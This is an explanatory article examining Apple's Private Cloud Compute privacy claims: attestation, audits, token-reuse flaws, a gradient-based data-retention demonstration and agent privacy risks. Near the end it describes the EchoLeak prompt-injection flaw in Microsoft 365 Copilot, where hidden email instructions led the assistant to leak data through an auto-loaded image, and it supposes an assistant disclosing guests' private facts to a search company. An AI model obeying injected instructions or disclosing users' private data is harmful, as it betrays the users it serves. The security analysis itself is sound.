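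Apple confirmed the attack and paid a bounty. Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-43509. In macOS 26.2, Apple moved the tokens to a store that programs can read only with special permission from Apple. This makes theft harder, but Zhou and colleagues found the fix incomplete. In April 2026, they reported that Apple was working on further patches.

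### What the tests leave open

The promise to keep no user data has had the least testing. Dittmar and colleagues could look for retained data only indirectly, by examining the answers. A better test of the code would be to send a made-up request to a node in the VRE and then search the node's memory and storage for traces of it. None of these researchers reports doing that, and none could search a production server.

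The evidence that nobody at Apple can read a request during processing has a similar gap. Selmanaj showed that information about requests could escape from a copy of the node software, but nobody in these studies tested whether an Apple administrator could access the text of requests on a live machine.

The experiments provide more evidence about whether an attacker can single out one user. The service accepted tokens from the wrong device. This is bad for access control but mildly reassuring for privacy, because it suggests the servers were not tying tokens to particular machines. Non-targetability also depends on how the load balancer picks nodes, and neither university team reports doing the statistical audit that Apple says outsiders can do.

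Experts can inspect the software and find flaws in it, as Federighi said. It is less clear whether they can confirm what the live servers run. Ernst & Young's opinion supports Apple's process for certifying nodes, and Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that devices validate attestations. But Selmanaj found that a node could pass attestation with altered settings.

All of this evidence comes from PCC on Apple's own chips. The latest audit period ended on 30 April 2026, before Apple announced the Google-hosted servers. Apple has promised researchers access to live nodes on those servers "in research mode". That would let outsiders test the real hardware, although a node in research mode presumably does not answer users' requests.

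## What inspection cannot establish

The cryptographer Matthew Green, of Johns Hopkins University, began posting about PCC on the day Apple announced it. Digital Trends' *Apple hasn't answered the most important question about its AI features* (2024) quotes his thread. Green wrote that an excellent team given "a huge pile of money" and told to build the best private cloud would probably produce something like PCC. He also called it a real commitment by Apple not to "peek" at people's data. But he described building trustworthy computers as "literally the hardest problem in computer security", and he disliked the idea that a phone might use the service without notifying its owner.

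The security company Trail of Bits reached a similar verdict the same week in *PCC*. It rated the design excellent as conventional security, but warned that attestation would give users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned the attestation keys. It also asked whether Apple would ever train models on PCC. Training would break the promise that a request leaves no trace, because a model retains traces of the data it learns from.

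Green and Trail of Bits were judging Apple's description of PCC. Trail of Bits acknowledged that it had read only Apple's blog post, and Apple didn't open PCC's software to all researchers until October. Their praise is good evidence that the design is sensible, but it can't show that Apple built what it described.

Homomorphic encryption would make most of these doubts irrelevant, because it lets a server compute on encrypted data that it cannot read. Trail of Bits considered it still too slow for large language models in the cloud, so users have to rely on evidence about what PCC's servers do with the requests they read.

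### Knowing the program without knowing what it does

Attestation lets a phone confirm which program a server is running, but the phone can't tell from the program's fingerprint whether the program keeps copies of what it reads. Computer scientists have written about this gap since at least 2004. Husain and Nguyen built a working example of it around PCC in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (2026).

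They chose Apple Reference Image, a service Apple announced in September 2026 to show that a photograph is what an iPhone's camera captured. The phone sends the full raw photograph to PCC, where the server must read the pixels to verify the camera's digital signatures and develop the raw data into an ordinary JPEG.

Husain and Nguyen simulated PCC's checks on their own computer and wrote two server programs. Both resized a photograph and returned it as a JPEG, but one also secretly kept data about it. The simulated phone accepted any server that had a valid attestation and whose fingerprint was in the transparency log. In tests with 27 public-domain photographs, both programs passed the checks and returned byte-for-byte identical images. When the researchers removed the program that kept data from the log, the phone rejected it, so the checks were working.

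The dishonest program kept about 48 KB per photograph. It shrank the photo to 64 × 64 pixels and used it for one step of training a small neural network. Then it saved part of the gradient, the numbers that show how to adjust the network to reduce its error. Each neuron in the network's first layer computes z = w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values, and w and b are numbers the network learns. If L is the error, then:

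- ∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂z) · x
- ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂z

Dividing ∂L/∂w by ∂L/∂b gives the picture x, provided that ∂L/∂b is not zero. Husain and Nguyen recovered all 27 small pictures this way, with no pixel off by more than 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is rounding error.

The saved gradient is just the small picture multiplied by a single number, so recovering the picture is easy. The method also needs a gradient computed from one photograph at a time and a suitable kind of network. But it shows that a company could truthfully say it had deleted every photograph and still hold data that amounts to copies.

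Husain and Nguyen tested neither Apple's servers nor the VRE, and they don't accuse Apple of keeping photographs. The main weakness of their example is that they approved both programs themselves. To do the same in practice, Apple would have to enter the dishonest program in the transparency log, then publish it for researchers to analyze.

The program would also need a way to get the data out. Husain and Nguyen's version wrote to a disk. Apple's limits on what a node can store and send out would make that harder, and any hidden channel would be one more thing for researchers to find.

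### Whether inspectors would find it

If a release secretly copied users' data, researchers might find out too late to help those users, because Apple can take up to 90 days to publish a release. Outside experts can't check a release before they can download it, although Apple (2026) said when it announced the rebuilt Siri that they can verify its privacy promise "at any time".

Dittmar and colleagues point out that researchers who do have a release face compiled code without symbols, the names that programmers give to functions and variables. Apple has released source code for some components, but it would help more if Apple offered reproducible builds, which let anyone who compiles the source get exactly the same file. Researchers could then compile Apple's source, compare the file's fingerprint with the log, and know that the servers run the code they had read. Without reproducible builds,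 the source is still a helpful guide, but it may not match the software on the servers.

Inspecting the published code can mislead. Someone who read only the token signature check there would have thought the live nodes enforced it, but Dittmar and colleagues found that they didn't.

flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* makes a little too much of the problem. It objects that without a reproducible build, nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source is what runs on a node. That is right about the source. But researchers can still examine the compiled program, whose fingerprint is in the log, so any backdoor in the program would be in the file they have. It would just be harder to spot.

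Apple had approved the releases that contained CVE-2026-20685, the flaw that earned Sentry's founder his reward, so a valid attestation did not protect against it. As far as anyone knows, that flaw was an honest mistake, but someone planting a backdoor could disguise it as the same sort of mistake.

Husain and Nguyen note that a neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can produce complicated behaviour that nobody could find by reading the program around them. They therefore want Apple to give the photo program only temporary memory, and to disable permanent storage and outgoing connections unless the program needs them and independent auditors have examined them. This is sensible, because it is much easier to check that a program can't open a connection than to understand every calculation it makes. Apple already restricts its nodes in some of these ways, but no outsider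 has reported testing the restrictions on a live node.

### Who users still have to trust

Attestation starts from a key inside a chip, so users have to trust whoever made the chip and vouched for the key. On PCC's original servers, Apple did both. Apple also signs the server software and writes the phone software that checks it. Trail of Bits objects that Apple owns the keys, which amounts to objecting that Apple vouches for itself. Ernst & Young audits how Apple certifies its servers, but Apple commissions the audit.

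Users also rely on the relay company not to share their internet addresses with Apple. Trail of Bits doubted that a statistical audit of the load balancer would always expose targeting. It thought an attacker who controlled both the load balancer and a node could fake the statistics, unless the auditors collected their data from the network itself.

Even an honest manufacturer can make a faulty chip. Earlier in 2024, Trail of Bits had disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some graphics processors that let an attacker on the same machine read another person's chatbot output. The flaw affected some of Apple's chips but not Nvidia's. In *Analysis of Apple's New AI Private Compute Cloud*, Walsh, who works for the security software company IronCore Labs, thought PCC solid overall but was disappointed that Apple hadn't described any defence against side channels and didn't appear to encrypt the servers'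 memory.

The move to Google Cloud reduces some of these problems, since Apple requires hardware from two independent vendors to attest to the most sensitive components. It makes others worse, because a serious flaw in the parts from Intel, Nvidia or Google might be enough to expose data.

Both can be true. Suppose, for illustration, that each vendor independently has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The chance that an attack needing two particular vendors to fail is possible is then 0.01% (0.01²), a hundredth of what it would be if the attack needed only one. For an attack that works when any of the three fails, the chance is about 3% (1 − 0.99³), roughly three times what it would be with a single vendor. The overall effect depends on which kind of attack is more common, and there is too little public detail to tell.

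On his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), Green also called the details "just a bit vague". He thought the arrangement was probably good enough to keep Google and Apple out of people's data, but left open whether it would stop Cozy Bear, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence.

Using more vendors does not guard against a dishonest program that Apple has approved, because Apple still decides which software its devices trust. Husain and Nguyen point out that their example therefore applies to Google's machines as much as to Apple's.

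Florian Schaub, who studies privacy at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that consumers often can't inspect code, but that Apple's openness at least helps outsiders validate its claims. Most users are therefore also trusting that someone competent is inspecting the code.

### Notice and choice

In 2024, Green complained that people wouldn't necessarily know when a request left the phone: "It will just happen. Magically." That is still largely true. In its September 2026 privacy notice, Apple tells users that Apple Intelligence "may" send a request to PCC. Users who have turned on the Apple Intelligence Report can check afterwards, but the report may omit recent requests if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled.

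Users can't choose to keep everything on the device, either. In June 2026, somebody asked on Apple's developer forum whether organisations could allow only the on-device features in the new version 27 systems. An Apple product manager replied in *Apple Intelligence Management* that Apple doesn't provide a way to do this, though organisations can turn off individual features that may use PCC. Apple doesn't mention such an option in its September notice.

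Even identifying which features can use PCC is hard. boberito (2025), in *IQ Check*, found no clear official list and instead searched a Mac's diagnostic files for models marked as server-side. The files showed that Mail's suggested replies could use PCC, although they hadn't done so in boberito's earlier tests. According to boberito, Apple has firmly refused to give administrators a control for this, even though the system evidently has the information such a control would need.

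boberito also quotes a passage from Apple's security guide about storing data between requests. PCC may in future keep some user data for a limited time, encrypted with a key from the user's device. It would delete its own copy of the key after each request, so it couldn't read the data until the device sent the key again. That would protect the contents, but it would be hard to reconcile with Federighi's "never stored". An organisation with a legal duty to control where its data is kept might also object.

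In Apple's defence, PCC is meant to protect data as well as the phone does, and if it does, asking permission each time would only add another prompt for people to click through. But sceptics doubt that the server is as safe as the phone. A doctor who isn't persuaded by Apple's evidence has to give up the features that might use PCC, including those that sometimes run on the device.

Apple can choose when to ask for permission to send data to Google Cloud. 9to5Mac reported the permission prompt in July 2026, and Cult of Mac notes that it appears while the person is using the feature.

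The lack of notice and choice is a fair criticism of PCC, but it doesn't break Federighi's promise. He said in the keynote that the device would work out where to run a request, and he didn't offer users a choice.

### When the assistant can act

By June 2026, Green accepted much of Apple's central claim. He believed that private inference probably protects users' data from the company running the model, but his concern had shifted to agents. He compared a model that can only read and answer to an assistant locked in a windowless room. An assistant that can search the web and send messages is more useful, he said, but privacy then depends on what it discloses.

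Green gives the example of a business dinner for six. The assistant learns from the host's messages that a guest called Mike is allergic to Szechuan peppercorn, and it may also learn that he is having an affair. If it then gives an outside search company thirty facts about the guests and asks for a suitable restaurant, the company would learn things the host never meant to share, even if PCC worked perfectly.

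Siri may not work this way. A reader replied under the essay that Apple's agents have no access to the public internet and rely on an index that Apple compiles in advance, but gave no sources. Apple's privacy notice says that Apple Intelligence can use Search "to go out to the web" for current information. The notice also describes private information retrieval, a cryptographic way to look something up in a database without revealing the query. Apple uses this for suggested images, among other things, but doesn't say it covers web searches. The technique could hide some simple lookups, but it can't help with a message the assistant is supposed to send to another person.

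A prompt injection attack on Siri could also succeed even if every PCC node ran exactly the software that researchers had inspected. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Scientific American describes EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An attacker could send a single email, and Copilot would follow the instructions hidden in it when the recipient later asked about something unrelated. The stolen data left through an image that the software loaded automatically, so the victim didn't have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before any known attack.

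Federighi's 2024 claim would still be true if an assistant told a search engine about Mike's affair, because it covered only what happens to a request inside PCC, such as whether a node secretly keeps a copy. Apple's current wording limits the promise to times "when Private Cloud Compute is handling users' requests". Many people who hear "never accessible to anyone" will not notice that limit.

Green also worries that a government could order a company to make its agents report suspected crimes. He points to British powers to demand changes to companies' systems, and to Apple's 2021 proposal to check users' photos for child sexual abuse material. Whether such an order would break Federighi's promise depends on what Apple had to change. If Apple altered PCC's software to pass requests to the police, the promise would be false, and the altered software would have to appear in the log, where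 researchers could eventually find it.

Apple could also comply by changing the phone. In the design Apple published in 2024, the user's device writes the prompt and sends it to PCC. Apple could make the phone add an instruction to flag suspicious messages and then report the answer. The server software's fingerprint would stay the same, so researchers would have to find the change in the iPhone's software.
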